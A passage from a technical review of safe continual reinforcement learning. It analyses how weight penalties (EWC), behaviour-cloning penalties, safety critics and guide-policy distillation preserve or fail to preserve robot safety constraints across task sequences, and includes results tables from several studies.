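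Safe EWC's cost did not jump in the same way. However, the arm failed nearly every faucet attempt and most button attempts, so it may seldom have made the movements that endanger the mug. In their general discussion of the training curves, Coursey and colleagues report that all methods had more violations at the start of a task, even though the safety rule stayed the same.

### EWC's share of the safety gain

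The ablation experiment has no run with the cost-shaped reward but without EWC, so we can't tell whether EWC contributed to the fall in cost.

On both running robots, Safe EWC had a lower total cost than PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, the closest substitutes for the missing run. But the methods have different objectives. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are designed to keep cost under a limit, and their agents can get more reward by letting cost rise close to it. Safe EWC subtracts 5 for every violation, so its agent always has an incentive to reduce cost further. If each visit contributes about fifty recorded averages, the cost per episode on Ant was 16 to 20 for PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, below the limit of 25, and about 6 for Safe EWC. The different objectives could explain this gap even if EWC had no effect.

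Comparing forgetting doesn't help either. Safe EWC forgot less than PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID on HalfCheetah, but more on Ant.

The first step of the ablation, from plain PPO to PPO with EWC, also changes the size of the network. Coursey and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, and the search chose 32 units per layer for PPO and 128 for PPO with EWC on the mug tasks, and 32 and 64 on Ant. The batch sizes also differ on all three benchmarks. Even EWC's effect on ordinary forgetting is therefore uncertain.

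A more basic limitation is that plain EWC never started with a safe policy to preserve. It trained only on reward, so on the intact robots the old weights it preserved already belonged to an agent that ran too fast. The experiments confirm that a weight penalty can't make an unsafe policy safe, but they don't test whether it can preserve a safe policy. Testing this would require training an agent with a cost signal until it meets the limit, then training it on the next task without the signal, once with EWC and once without, and measuring the cost on the first task again. *SafeAdapt* reports a small-scale test of this kind in grid worlds, where EWC could still lose the safe behaviour of the first task.

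Both Coursey studies measure forgetting by reward or success, which can move in the opposite direction to safety on a robot with a speed limit. An agent that returns to its intact body and runs more slowly than before has lost reward, but its cost has probably fallen. One that returns and no longer keeps to the speed limit can earn more reward than before, so its score would show no forgetting.

### A cost term without a gradient

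In another test on HalfCheetah, Coursey and colleagues added κC to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The total cost was 6,422.6 (standard deviation 3,476.4), compared with 393.1 for Safe EWC. They suggest the κC term may have been too weak relative to the reward and the EWC penalty.

However, all the figures for this variant, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for plain EWC to the last decimal place. This suggests that the term had no effect at all, because even a weak term would have changed the weights slightly, and small differences tend to grow over millions of training steps.

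This is what we would expect if C is simply the cost recorded from the simulator. PPO's update follows, roughly, the gradient

mean of A(s,a) · ∂ log π_θ(a|s) / ∂θ

where A(s,a) measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Subtracting κC from the reward lowers A for actions that lead to costs, so training makes those actions less likely. Adding κC to the loss doesn't change A. It adds a number that doesn't depend on the weights, and the gradient of such a number is zero. Making κ a million times larger would make no difference either.

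It is also possible that the table repeats the plain EWC results by mistake. Either way, the test isn't evidence that a cost term in the loss is weaker than one in the reward. A fair test would multiply the cost by the log-probability of the action, or use a cost critic's estimate of how much each action adds to future cost, as PPO-Lag does.

### Weight penalties combined with barrier functions

Some earlier work in control theory combines weight penalties with barrier functions, which grow steeply as the system approaches the edge of its allowed region. *Online Continual Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimal Control of Mobile Robot Formations* (Ganie and Jagannathan, 2024) uses this combination for robots that follow a leader in formation. The barrier function enforces the limits on the robots' states. A separate weight penalty for each layer reduces forgetting, with the importance of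 weights estimated from the critic's prediction error (the Bellman residual) instead of the Fisher information. The paper reports a 35% improvement in performance in simulation. This figure doesn't show how much the weight penalty helped keep the robots within their limits, because the barrier function also does that.

Two related designs penalise changes to a critic's weights. Farzanegan and Jagannathan (2023), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Formulation For Zero-Sum Game-Based Constrained Optimal Tracking*, build weight consolidation into the critic's update rule and support their analysis with a numerical example. Ganie and Jagannathan, in *Safety Aware Continual Reinforcement Learning-Based Output Tracking Control*, penalise changes to both actor and critic weights in a controller for a two-link robot arm. Barrier functions again keep the arm's output within its safe set. A critic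 in optimal control normally estimates the total tracking error and effort that the controller tries to minimise, so it corresponds to a reward critic here. Neither study therefore tests whether protecting a separate cost critic would help.

### A two-by-two experiment on a robot arm

Josifovski and colleagues designed the clearest test of what EWC adds to a cost signal. A KUKA industrial arm moves two of its joints to reach one of four targets and then holds its position. An episode lasts up to ten seconds but stops early if a joint reaches its safety limit.

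They first trained a policy in simulation on all four targets, with large random variations in the sensor readings and joint mechanics. They then adapted it to one target at a time, for 100 episodes each, on the real arm and in a realistic simulation. During adaptation they lowered the cost limit to a tenth of its original value. They ran every combination of training with or without cost and with or without EWC, using five seeds. They applied EWC only to the policy, with λ = 1.

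| | Without EWC | With EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Slightly better reward, but the arm hits its joint limits | The same |
| Reward and cost | Cost falls quickly, but performance on other targets is worse | Cost falls more slowly, and performance on other targets is nearly as good |

Without the cost signal, the arm learned to speed up, overshoot the target and run into its joint limits, and EWC did not prevent this. The arm learned this behaviour partly because the reward is minus the distance to the target at each step, but zero after a safety stop. If the arm stays 0.2 units from the target for all 100 steps, it earns a total reward of −20. If it instead hits a joint limit at step 30 from the same distance, it earns −6, because the remaining 70 steps add no negative reward. The cost of the stop is the distance times the remaining steps, here 14, which cancels the gain. An agent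 that ignores this cost can therefore benefit from hitting the limit, although the benefit is small once it can hold the arm close to the target.

This is a hard test for EWC because the new training rewards unsafe behaviour, as in the opposing task of the two-weight example, where a small λ gave almost no protection and a large one gave a lot. Josifovski and colleagues tested only one value of λ, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the violations. Their result still shows that a penalty weak enough to allow adaptation can fail to protect a limit when breaking it earns more reward.

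With the cost signal, both versions reduced the cost, usually by moving more slowly near the target or staying further from it. The version without EWC adapted faster after each switch but specialised in the current target. On the real arm, it started each new target with a much lower reward than the other methods. The version with EWC performed almost as well on the other targets as on the current one. When Josifovski and colleagues added reward and cost together, the version with EWC was the only method that improved on the original policy across all four targets.

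This result is good evidence that EWC helps retain general ability, but it is less clear how much EWC helps retain safety. The paper describes the gap between current and other targets mainly in terms of reward and cost combined, and reports that training with cost lowered overall cost both with and without EWC. The benefit of EWC could therefore be mostly in reward.

The conditions were also favourable to EWC. The Fisher information came from simulated episodes with all four targets, so it covered the behaviour tested later. As the theory predicts, among the 128 weights leading to the policy's outputs, those with higher Fisher values changed less under EWC. Without EWC, the changes were larger and unrelated to the Fisher values.

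EWC also had a drawback for safety. After transfer to the new conditions, the original policy hit the joint limits on some targets, and the agent with EWC took longer to become safe on those targets. A weight penalty can therefore slow the correction of unsafe behaviour that appears only after deployment.

Josifovski and colleagues then tried a harder task in which the arm, now using all seven joints, had to grasp a five-centimetre box without hitting its stand. They compared the original policy only with the version that had both EWC and the cost signal. Adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 60% on the real arm and from 20% to 40% in the realistic simulation, and it eliminated the recorded collision cost in both. They didn't test adaptation without EWC, so the results support the combination as a way to adapt a robot but don't show what the weight penalty contributed. They also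 adapted the arm to a single box position and didn't report how well it did at others. Every success rate is a multiple of 20%, so with five seeds, each rate may come from just one attempt per seed.

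## Transfer experiments: carrying over a safe policy or a safety critic

In the experiments above, EWC on its own rarely had a safe policy to preserve, whereas transfer experiments begin by training one. An agent first learns to avoid danger in a setting where violations do no harm, then uses that policy, or a critic trained alongside it, to learn a new task under a safety limit. These experiments measure safety on the new task and never return to the old one, so they provide evidence about safety violations after a switch but little evidence about retention.

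### A guide that never sees the goal

Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced SaGui ("safe guide") in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and extended it in their 2023 paper. The guide is a policy trained on cost, without access to the later task's reward. Because it could meet any cost limit by standing still, they also reward it for the distance it moves at each step and encourage it to vary its actions.

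The experiments use Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot drives across a flat map to a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot senses the goal and the hazards through separate readings, and the guide gets only the hazard readings. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the guide's task is also safe in the target task if the information the guide lacks doesn't affect future cost and the target's cost limit is at least as high as the guide's.

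As written, the first condition must hold for every policy in the target task, which is too strict. A policy that drives straight to the goal incurs more cost when a hazard lies in the way, so the goal's position affects its future cost. The proof seems to need the condition only for policies that ignore the goal, such as the guide. The theorem therefore covers the guide, but not the policy that learns to reach the goal.

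### Distillation toward the guide

The policy for the target task, the student, is a new network. Its reward includes an extra term:

r + β · log( π_guide(a|s) / π_student(a|s) )

Averaged over the student's actions, the extra term is −β · KL(student‖guide), which corresponds to KL(new‖old) in the earlier sections. A diagram in both papers shows the opposite direction. In the braking example, the guide brakes with probability 0.982 and the student with probability 0.5. Each swing lowers the student's reward by 3.3β and each braking action raises it by 0.7β, for an average loss of 1.3β. The final algorithm adds only β · log π_guide(a|s) and uses a separate constraint to keep the student's actions random enough, so it only approximates the KL penalty.

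The student is compared with the guide in the states the student visits during the new task, so the anchor states come from that task. A guide from the faucet task would therefore not directly preserve the robot arm's behaviour at the faucet.

Yang and colleagues set β equal to the Lagrange multiplier ν, so the penalty pulls the student strongly toward the guide while the student is unsafe, then weakens as it becomes safe so that it can focus on reward. This suits learning a new task but would work poorly for retaining an old one. If the arm pushes the button safely, ν falls towards zero and the penalty disappears, even if the arm has become dangerous at the faucet. For retention, β would have to depend on an estimate of the cost at the faucet.

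### Shared control

Distillation takes time, and an untrained student can do damage in the meantime, so SaGui lets the guide choose some of the actions.

In the more successful version, called control-switch, the student starts each episode, and after the first step with a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. In the other version, linear-decay, the guide acts often at first and less often as training goes on. The student also learns from the guide's experience. Under control-switch, a quarter of the student's training samples come from the guide, and the algorithm gives less weight to actions that the student would be unlikely to take.

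Control-switch can't prevent the first unsafe step of an episode. This is acceptable in Safety Gym, where a robot can drive out of a hazard and the limits allow several unsafe steps per episode. Control-switch would work badly for the arm, because the guide would take over only once the mug had started to tip.

### How far SaGui prevented violations

Yang and colleagues tested three maps, with ten random seeds each. The static map has one hazard and a fixed goal. The semi-dynamic map has four hazards and four vases in fixed positions, and a goal that moves between episodes. The dynamic map has eight hazards and a vase, and everything moves between episodes. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on unsafe steps per episode is 5 for the static map, 8 for the semi-dynamic map and 25 for the dynamic map.

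The 2022 paper claims that the method "almost completely prevents" violations on the target task, and the 2023 paper concludes that the method never violates the constraints. Both claims are based on plots of the average cost per episode and apply only to control-switch. Linear-decay failed to keep training safe on the semi-dynamic and dynamic maps.

"Violation" here means an average cost above the limit, and an average over ten runs can hide a run that exceeded it. The papers show standard deviations but don't report how many runs or episodes exceeded the limit. They also leave out the guide's training, when violations were allowed. The results support only the narrower claim that control-switch kept average cost within the limit throughout training on the target task.

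The baselines did much worse. SAC-Lagrangian, which SaGui is built on, and CPO both broke the limit early in training when they started from scratch, and neither ever became safe on the dynamic map.

Yang and colleagues also trained both algorithms on the movement reward under the cost limit and then continued training the same networks on the target task. This is the most relevant comparison for forgetting, because these agents could first learn safe behaviour and still had a cost signal afterwards, but had no penalty for departing from what they had learned. Pretraining brought little safety benefit and sometimes made the results worse, although it helped CPO find a better final policy on the static map.

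This suggests that a safe starting point and a continuing cost signal may not be enough. However, SaGui's advantage over these baselines could come from shared control, distillation or a new network. The pretrained SAC-Lagrangian agent also started with a reward critic that had learned the wrong reward, which Yang and colleagues describe as a particular difficulty.

### The contribution of distillation

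The ablation experiments changed one part of SaGui at a time, but only on the static map, the easiest of the three.

| Version | Cost during training | Student trained for the target task |
|---|---|---|
| SaGui with control-switch, β = ν | Within the limit | Safe, with high reward |
| Constant β | Similar to SaGui | Learns more slowly |
| β falls on a fixed schedule | Similar to SaGui | Learns more slowly |
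| Student always acts | Over the limit early on | About as good as SaGui's |
| Guide always acts | Within the limit | Fails to become safe and do the task well |
| Guide trained without the movement reward | Within the limit | Becomes safe slowly, with lower reward |

All of these runs include the distillation term, so they can't show how much it contributes. Distillation alone didn't prevent early violations in the version where the student always acts, and it didn't guarantee a safe student in the version where the guide always acts.

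Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a comparison with Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) that distillation ensures the student's safety. EGPO replaces the student's actions with an expert's when the two differ too much, and has no distillation term like SaGui's. It was safe during training, but its student was unsafe without the expert. However, EGPO's expert, unlike SaGui's guide, had already learned the target task, and EGPO defines safety at each step instead of over an episode. Because of these other differences, the comparison is only weak evidence for distillation. A better test would run SaGui with control-switch and β = 0.

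The evidence on learning speed is better. Setting β equal to ν made the student learn faster than either alternative. SaGui also quickly found policies that performed about as well as EGPO's, although SaGui's guide had no information about the goal.

The guide without the movement reward (last row of the table) was safe but explored only a small part of the map, and its student learned slowly. Safety alone therefore doesn't make a policy a good anchor, because one that explores little can slow the student's learning without making the student any safer.

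### A safety critic as a filter

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) carries over both a policy and a critic. Its method, SQRL, first trains both on an easier task where failures are tolerable. The critic estimates the risk that an action will lead to a failure, such as a fall, which ends the episode. It is a cost critic where the cost is 1 at failure and 0 otherwise.

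On the new task, the agent samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is above a threshold (0.1 by default). It picks from the rest according to their probability under the policy. If every sampled action is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The actor's loss also penalises risky actions, using a Lagrange multiplier, so the policy should learn to propose actions below the threshold.

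A safe policy gives the critic few examples of dangerous actions to learn from, so SQRL's pretraining favours actions just under the risk threshold. The critic also learns mainly from recent episodes collected with the filter on. If it learned from episodes across all of training, it might rate a cautious action as dangerous only because an early, unskilled policy had failed soon afterwards.

The default discount of 0.7 limits how far ahead the filter can detect failures. If an action is certain to lead to failure in six steps, its estimated risk is 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12 and the filter rejects it, but at seven steps the estimate falls to 0.08 and the filter accepts it. If the arm needs ten steps to stop, the filter could therefore accept an action that makes a collision unavoidable. A discount closer to 1 would help, but would also make the critic harder to train accurately.

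### Results with the carried-over critic

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated task. In the first, an agent has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer path around them. In the second, a four-legged robot that learned to walk at 0.3 m/s has to reach 0.4 m/s without falling, or walk with 25% more friction under its feet. In the third, a robot hand has to turn a cube further than before without dropping it.

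All the methods had the same pretraining. The main comparison is with soft actor-critic (SAC), the same underlying algorithm without the safety critic.

| New task | With the safety critic | SAC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal past lava | Falls in about 1% of attempts | Learns the task, but less safely |
| Walk faster | Falls about 5% of the time | Falls about three times as often |
| Turn the cube further | Fewest drops of any method | More drops, but better performance |

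This is fairly good evidence that a critic from one task can make learning a similar task safer. SAC had the same pretraining, so the difference can't be explained by starting with a policy trained on the easier task. But the experiments don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the extra term in the actor's loss. The new tasks are also mostly harder versions of the old ones, where the same movements remain dangerous.

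The method also comes with a proof that every policy during learning stays below the risk threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that a safe action always exists, and that the pretraining data covers every state and action that occurs in the new task. These are strong assumptions, and the last is the hardest to accept, because a robot that walks faster than before will reach states it has never visited. The proof also bounds only the discounted risk, which can be much lower than the actual chance of a fall. Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim that their experiments meet these assumptions, and they leave the critic's behaviour in unfamiliar states for future work.

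### A frozen critic and the limit of a weight penalty

Freezing a cost critic is roughly equivalent to training it with an infinitely strong weight penalty, so these experiments are the closest evidence on how a strong EWC penalty on a cost critic would perform.

The SQRL paper does not make entirely clear how much of its evidence comes from a frozen critic. Its algorithm for the new task updates the policy and the multipliers but not the critic. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes a safety layer that adapts along with the policy, and one of its proofs uses a critic that matches each new policy.

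In an appendix, Srinivasan and colleagues compare the walking robot with and without continued training of the critic. They report that continued training brought significantly higher reward on the faster task because the frozen critic was too pessimistic. This fits the earlier argument that a protected critic becomes outdated and can make an agent needlessly cautious. An outdated critic may also explain the results on the cube task, since they note that the filtered policy could be too cautious there.

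These findings count against a very strong weight penalty on a cost critic when the new task demands more than the old one. A moderate penalty might keep most of the old knowledge and still let the critic adjust, but SQRL's experiments don't test one. Updating the critic also has a drawback, because it learns about new dangers partly from failures on the new task, which the filter is supposed to prevent.

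It is an open question whether the robot would still walk safely at 0.3 m/s, with or without the filter. Testing it on the old task again would help answer this. The filter might still catch most dangerous actions, even though the policy has changed.

### The old policy as a fallback

A system can also avoid the problem of an outdated critic by keeping the old policy itself. SOOPER, a method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), does this. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to the estimated future cost of taking that action and then following the old policy. If the total reaches the limit, the old policy takes over immediately.

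Ignoring the discount, suppose the arm's cost limit is 900 and it has already incurred a cost of 100. Beside the mug, the estimated future cost is 360 for moving closer and 36,000 for swinging. The totals are 460 and 36,100, so the arm may move closer, but the old policy takes over before the arm can swing. SaGui's control-switch would change policies only after the mug tipped.

SOOPER raises its cost estimates where its model of the environment is uncertain. The new policy trains in that model, where an episode ends whenever the old policy would have taken over. The new policy then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the old policy would have earned from there, so avoiding a takeover increases its reward only if it can safely earn more.

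Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the agent's actions, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the old policy is safe in every version of the environment that is plausible under the model. They also report better safety and performance than other methods on two simulated benchmarks, and they tested the method on a real robot.

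For a sequence of tasks, SOOPER suggests keeping the constraint outside the network that learns. The new policy can then forget safe behaviour without causing an accident, as long as the fallback policy and its critic stay in place. The fallback must also be safe in every later task, and one that has learned only to avoid mugs won't prevent accidents with a new kind of hazard.

### Distillation since 2025

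*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to SaGui, and the first author of the SaGui papers also worked on it. It presents a method for changing lanes on a motorway. As in SaGui, a teacher learns in a simpler setting where only movement is rewarded, and a safety multiplier sets how strongly the teacher influences the student's value estimates.

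The cost rises as the time gap to a nearby vehicle shrinks below a threshold. The teacher takes over when recent cost exceeds a separate threshold, which adapts to how safely the student has been driving. The method also gives less weight to teacher actions that fit poorly with the student's current policy.

The method raised average speed by 6.9% and reduced the crash ratio by 75% compared with PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, so the student didn't become safer simply by driving slowly. However, the 75% reduction is relative and could mean a fall from 4% to 1% or from 40% to 10%. It also measures the combined effect of takeovers, distillation and reweighting. The study again has one source task and one target task.

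*PACT* (2026) uses a behaviour penalty to preserve a robot's skill at its task, rather than its safety. It starts with a policy that can already do the task and makes it safer over several rounds, tightening the cost constraints each time. A penalty on KL(new‖old) keeps each policy close to the one from the previous round. According to *PACT*, imposing the constraints in one step can push the robot into unfamiliar states where it can no longer do the task.

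A moving anchor of this kind could let the policy drift past a safety limit. Suppose each policy guides the learning of the next task, and each transfer raises the cost near old hazards by 10%. After ten transfers, that cost is 2.6 times as high, although no single increase looked alarming. Yang and colleagues suggest reusing one guide for many target tasks, mainly to spread the effort of training it. Reusing the guide would also prevent the build-up if each new student learned from the original.

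No published study appears to distil an earlier safe policy under cost limits over three or more tasks. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) uses a long task sequence without cost limits. Its method trains a separate teacher for each task and distils the teachers one after another into a shared model, using stored trajectories from earlier tasks. Forgetting averaged less than 5% on two robotic benchmarks, including Continual World, but this can't be attributed to distillation alone because the method also protects some weights and adds capacity for new tasks. According to the paper, the shared model may inherit its teachers' errors, and a limited store of experience may miss rare or safety-critical states.

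## Head-to-head experiments without cost limits

At least two studies have compared a weight penalty with a behaviour penalty on the same tasks, but both measured reward or success without limiting cost. In both studies, a behaviour penalty applied to suitable states beat the weight penalty, EWC. In some of the tests, the two penalties preserved the old skill about equally well, but the agent learned the new skill better with the behaviour penalty. The results depended heavily on the choice of states. One version of the KL penalty doubled an agent's score in one game but was useless in another.

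### Cloning and kickstarting

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, took policies that could already do part of a task and trained them on the whole task. They call the situations an agent meets from the start CLOSE, and those it reaches only by getting through the CLOSE ones FAR. A policy that already handles the FAR situations can lose that skill during long training on the CLOSE ones. This resembles moving an arm from the faucet task to the button task, except that both parts belong to one task, so the agent needs the old skill to score well at the end.

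They compared three penalties on the actor and did not penalise the critic. EWC penalised changes from the pretrained weights. Behavioural cloning (cloning) penalised behaviour instead, using KL(old‖new) on anchor states stored from the earlier training. Kickstarting used the same KL divergence, but on the states that the new policy visits as it trains. The distillation in SaGui also compares policies on the student's own states.

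For the arm, cloning would compare the old and new policies in states stored from the faucet task. Kickstarting would compare them while the arm practises pushing the button, so it would penalise the arm for not reaching towards the faucet.

### Two games and a robot with four jobs

NetHack is a dungeon exploration game whose levels are different every time, so an agent has to learn general strategies. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network trained to copy 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, a rule-based bot. The network played reasonably well but rarely left the first level. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning and tested the final agents over 1,000 games per run.

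| Agent | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5,218 | – |
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Further training, no penalty | 647 | 1.02 |
| EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Without a penalty, the policy lost nearly all its abilities during further training. EWC prevented much of this loss, but the agent still finished about a quarter below its starting score. Only the two behaviour penalties let the agent improve on its starting policy.

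This comparison wasn't perfectly even. The cloning penalty used states from the bot's own games, including deep levels that the starting policy seldom reached. The kickstarting penalty halved about every 35,000 updates, while the cloning penalty stayed constant. Some of kickstarting's lead over cloning may come from this fading, which gave the agent more freedom later in training. A fading penalty would be a poor way to keep a cost constraint unless a cost signal replaced it.

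The second game, Montezuma's Revenge, separates retention from new learning more clearly. The agent first learned to play from Room 7 onwards, then the whole game from Room 1. It took about 20 million steps to get back to Room 7, but the researchers tested it there throughout training. Without a penalty, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably and never fully recovered, even after the agent had returned. Both EWC and cloning kept the success rate close to that of the original policy. But cloning reached a higher score on the whole game, while EWC learned quickly at first and then levelled off. In the two-weight calculation, too, a diagonal penalty and a KL penalty gave similar protection, but the diagonal one restricted new learning more.

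However, in a version where the earlier training began at Room 14 instead, cloning didn't prevent the drop in that room. Storing more old states never made results worse, but it sometimes made no difference.

In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The starting policy could already do the last two jobs every time. After training with cloning on 10,000 stored states, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes, equivalent to about 95% per job. EWC did worse than both cloning and a method that kept old experience in the training data. Training without a penalty was no better than starting from scratch.

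The network had a separate output head for each task, so training on the hammer task couldn't directly change the head for pushing an object around the wall. The damage must have come through the shared layers. After 100,000 steps without a penalty, the success rate on the wall task had already fallen to zero, even though the policy still gave high probabilities to the right actions in part of the state space.

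### Situations that the agent no longer visits

Kickstarting did so badly in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm that Wołczyk and colleagues left out its results. Early in training, the agent visited only CLOSE situations, which the old policy had never learned to handle. The penalty therefore pulled the agent towards bad behaviour there and did nothing to preserve good behaviour in FAR. In NetHack, the old policy was decent in the early levels, so staying near it was sensible.

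A two-weight toy example in the same paper shows how a policy forgets what to do in states it doesn't visit. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation. The policy starts with weights it learned on the way back, where the correct action is always to go left.

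Such a policy can go left on the return trip because b is negative or because w is negative. If it relies on w, it already goes right on the way out, because the observation changes sign. If it relies on b, it goes left on both trips, and learning to go right on the way out raises b and makes it fail on the return trip. When c is small, training changes mainly b. With c = 0.1, one gradient step changes w by a tenth as much as b, and the change in w has only a hundredth as much effect on the choice of action as the change in b. As expected, forgetting was worse with a small c. It was also worse when the apple was further away, since the agent then spent longer practising the outward trip before it saw the return trip again.

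The paper didn't test penalties on this example, but their effects are easy to work out. Early in training, kickstarting would compare the policies almost entirely on the way out and would push the agent to go left, away from the apple. Cloning would compare them on the stored observation c and would let b rise as long as w fell enough to keep the agent going left on the way home.

The NetHack experiments contain a closer parallel to a safety constraint. In one branch of the dungeon, Sokoban, the player solves a puzzle by pushing boxes into place. This earns no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps later. The researchers loaded 200 games saved as the bot entered this branch and let their agents continue. The kickstarting agent had the best overall score but kept less of its puzzle-solving skill than the cloning agent, which came second overall. The kickstarting agent struggled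 to keep the skill because its own games contained no Sokoban levels early in training, whereas the cloning agent kept practising the puzzle on the bot's games.

Restraint near a mug has the same two features as the puzzle. The button task may give no reward for it, and an arm that avoids the mug seldom practises it. The finding that probably carries over best to cost constraints is that a behaviour penalty computed only on the new policy's states can miss a hazard for as long as the policy stays away from it. Some of the anchor states should therefore come from a store. But if the arm keeps meeting a hazard in the new task, braking as the old policy did is still correct, and kickstarting on those states alone could help. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of the two methods but didn't test a combination.

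### EWC and cloning over ten and twenty tasks

In the tests so far, the agent had one old policy to preserve. *Continual World* trains a simulated arm on a sequence of ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a faucet, and on a longer sequence that repeats them. Each task gets a million training steps.

The benchmark measures new-task learning as forward transfer. If A is the average success rate over the course of training on a task, and A_0 is the same average for a network that trains on that task alone, then

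forward transfer = (A − A_0) / (1 − A_0)

A value of 0 means earlier tasks made no difference, and a negative value means the agent learned more slowly than it would have from scratch. For example, if A_0 is 0.6, a transfer of −0.17 corresponds to an average success rate of 0.53.

The next table gives results for the twenty-task sequence. The first column shows the average success rate at the end of each task's own training, calculated by adding the reported forgetting to the final success rate. L2 is a weight penalty that treats every weight as equally important. PackNet is similar to a weight penalty but stricter, because it reserves a share of the weights for each task and then freezes them.

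| Method | Success after own training | Final success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

On average, EWC prevented nearly all the forgetting, but the arm learned each new task less well, with 62% success instead of 78%. PackNet avoided this drop, but it requires the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task.

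None of the methods in that study penalised changes in the policy's actions. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* added cloning on the same benchmark. It also varied how the arm collects its first 10,000 steps of data on each new task. By default, the arm moves at random. In the alternative, the program tries every earlier policy on the new task and collects the data using the one that earns the highest reward.

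| Method | First data from | Success, 10 tasks | Transfer, 10 tasks | Success, 20 tasks | Transfer, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Random actions | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| EWC | Best old policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Cloning | Random actions | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | – |
| Cloning | Best old policy | – | – | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Over twenty tasks, cloning led by 23 points with random data and by 16 points with data from old policies. The paper calls the version in the last row ClonEx-SAC. The EWC penalty wasn't the only reason for EWC's poor transfer, since the same penalty gave a clearly positive result when the early data came from old policies.

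The early data also matter for safety when an arm is working near a mug. Episodes in this benchmark last 200 steps, so 10,000 random steps equal fifty episodes of careless movement. Starting with an old policy that avoids the mug would probably be much safer, but the program would have to check each old policy's cost as well as its reward.

Cloning also seems to impair new-task learning little or not at all. Its final success rate of 0.83 is higher than the 0.78 that the network without a penalty reached just after training on each task. Cloning the actor made no clear difference to transfer on pairs of tasks, but over ten tasks, transfer was 0.41 with cloning and 0.31 without any penalty. The paper offers two untested explanations: the network may accumulate useful knowledge over a longer sequence, or the penalty may encourage more general features.

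The benchmark is a limited guide to constraints because each task has its own output head, and a new head lacks the caution learned in the old ones. A network could therefore keep its faucet behaviour perfectly and still hit the mug while learning to push the button. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), the original benchmark also used an early version of the tasks with flaws in the reward functions, which a later version fixed.

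These studies aren't fully independent either, since Maciej Wołczyk and Razvan Pascanu co-wrote all three that have supplied results so far. But Pascanu also co-wrote the original EWC paper, so there is no obvious reason to suspect a bias against EWC.

### Reusing a critic without holding it in place

Penalties on a reward critic lowered performance in *Disentangling Transfer*. *Continual World* found the same in a separate search over penalty strengths, where agents with EWC on the critic did clearly worse than those with EWC on the actor alone.

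An old critic can still be useful. *Disentangling Transfer* trained the arm on 100 pairs of tasks and carried over one component at a time from the first task to the second. Starting from the old critic's weights helped most, raising forward transfer by 0.20, compared with 0.09 for using the old policy to collect early data and 0.06 for starting from the old actor's weights.

Freezing every layer of the critic except its output head lowered forward transfer to −1.29, and transfer was negative for all 100 pairs. If a network trained from scratch averages 60% success, a transfer of −1.29 corresponds to an average of about 8%.

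One explanation in the paper is that critics learn partly from their own predictions about later states, so any bias a penalty adds to those predictions can feed back into training. A cost critic that learns this way would have the same weakness.

Starting a cost critic from the old weights and letting them change freely seems to be the sensible approach. If the system needs the old estimates later, for example to choose anchor states, it can keep a frozen copy.

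### The price of protecting every weight equally

Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested only methods that protect weights, so their results can't show which kind of penalty is better. The results do show how much a crude weight penalty reduces performance, and how much that reduction depends on the underlying algorithm. The researchers trained a robot arm on five tasks with two algorithms. SAC, which both Continual World studies use, learns from a large store of past experience, while PPO, which Coursey and colleagues use, learns only from recent experience. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

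| Method | SAC: final success | SAC: forgetting | SAC: transfer | PPO: final success | PPO: forgetting | PPO: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.212 | 0.764 | 0.458 | 0.164 | 0.271 | −0.007 |
| L2 | 0.639 | 0.072 | −0.886 | 0.348 | −0.016 | −0.138 |
| EWC | 0.817 | 0.051 | −0.127 | 0.375 | 0.015 | −0.050 |
| PackNet | 0.842 | −0.011 | −0.735 | 0.387 | 0.073 | −0.053 |

With SAC, L2 cut forgetting from 0.764 to 0.072, but transfer fell from 0.458 to −0.886. If training from scratch averages 60% success, that fall in transfer means average success during training drops from about 78% to 25%. The arm retained its old tasks largely because it had become so hard to train on new ones.

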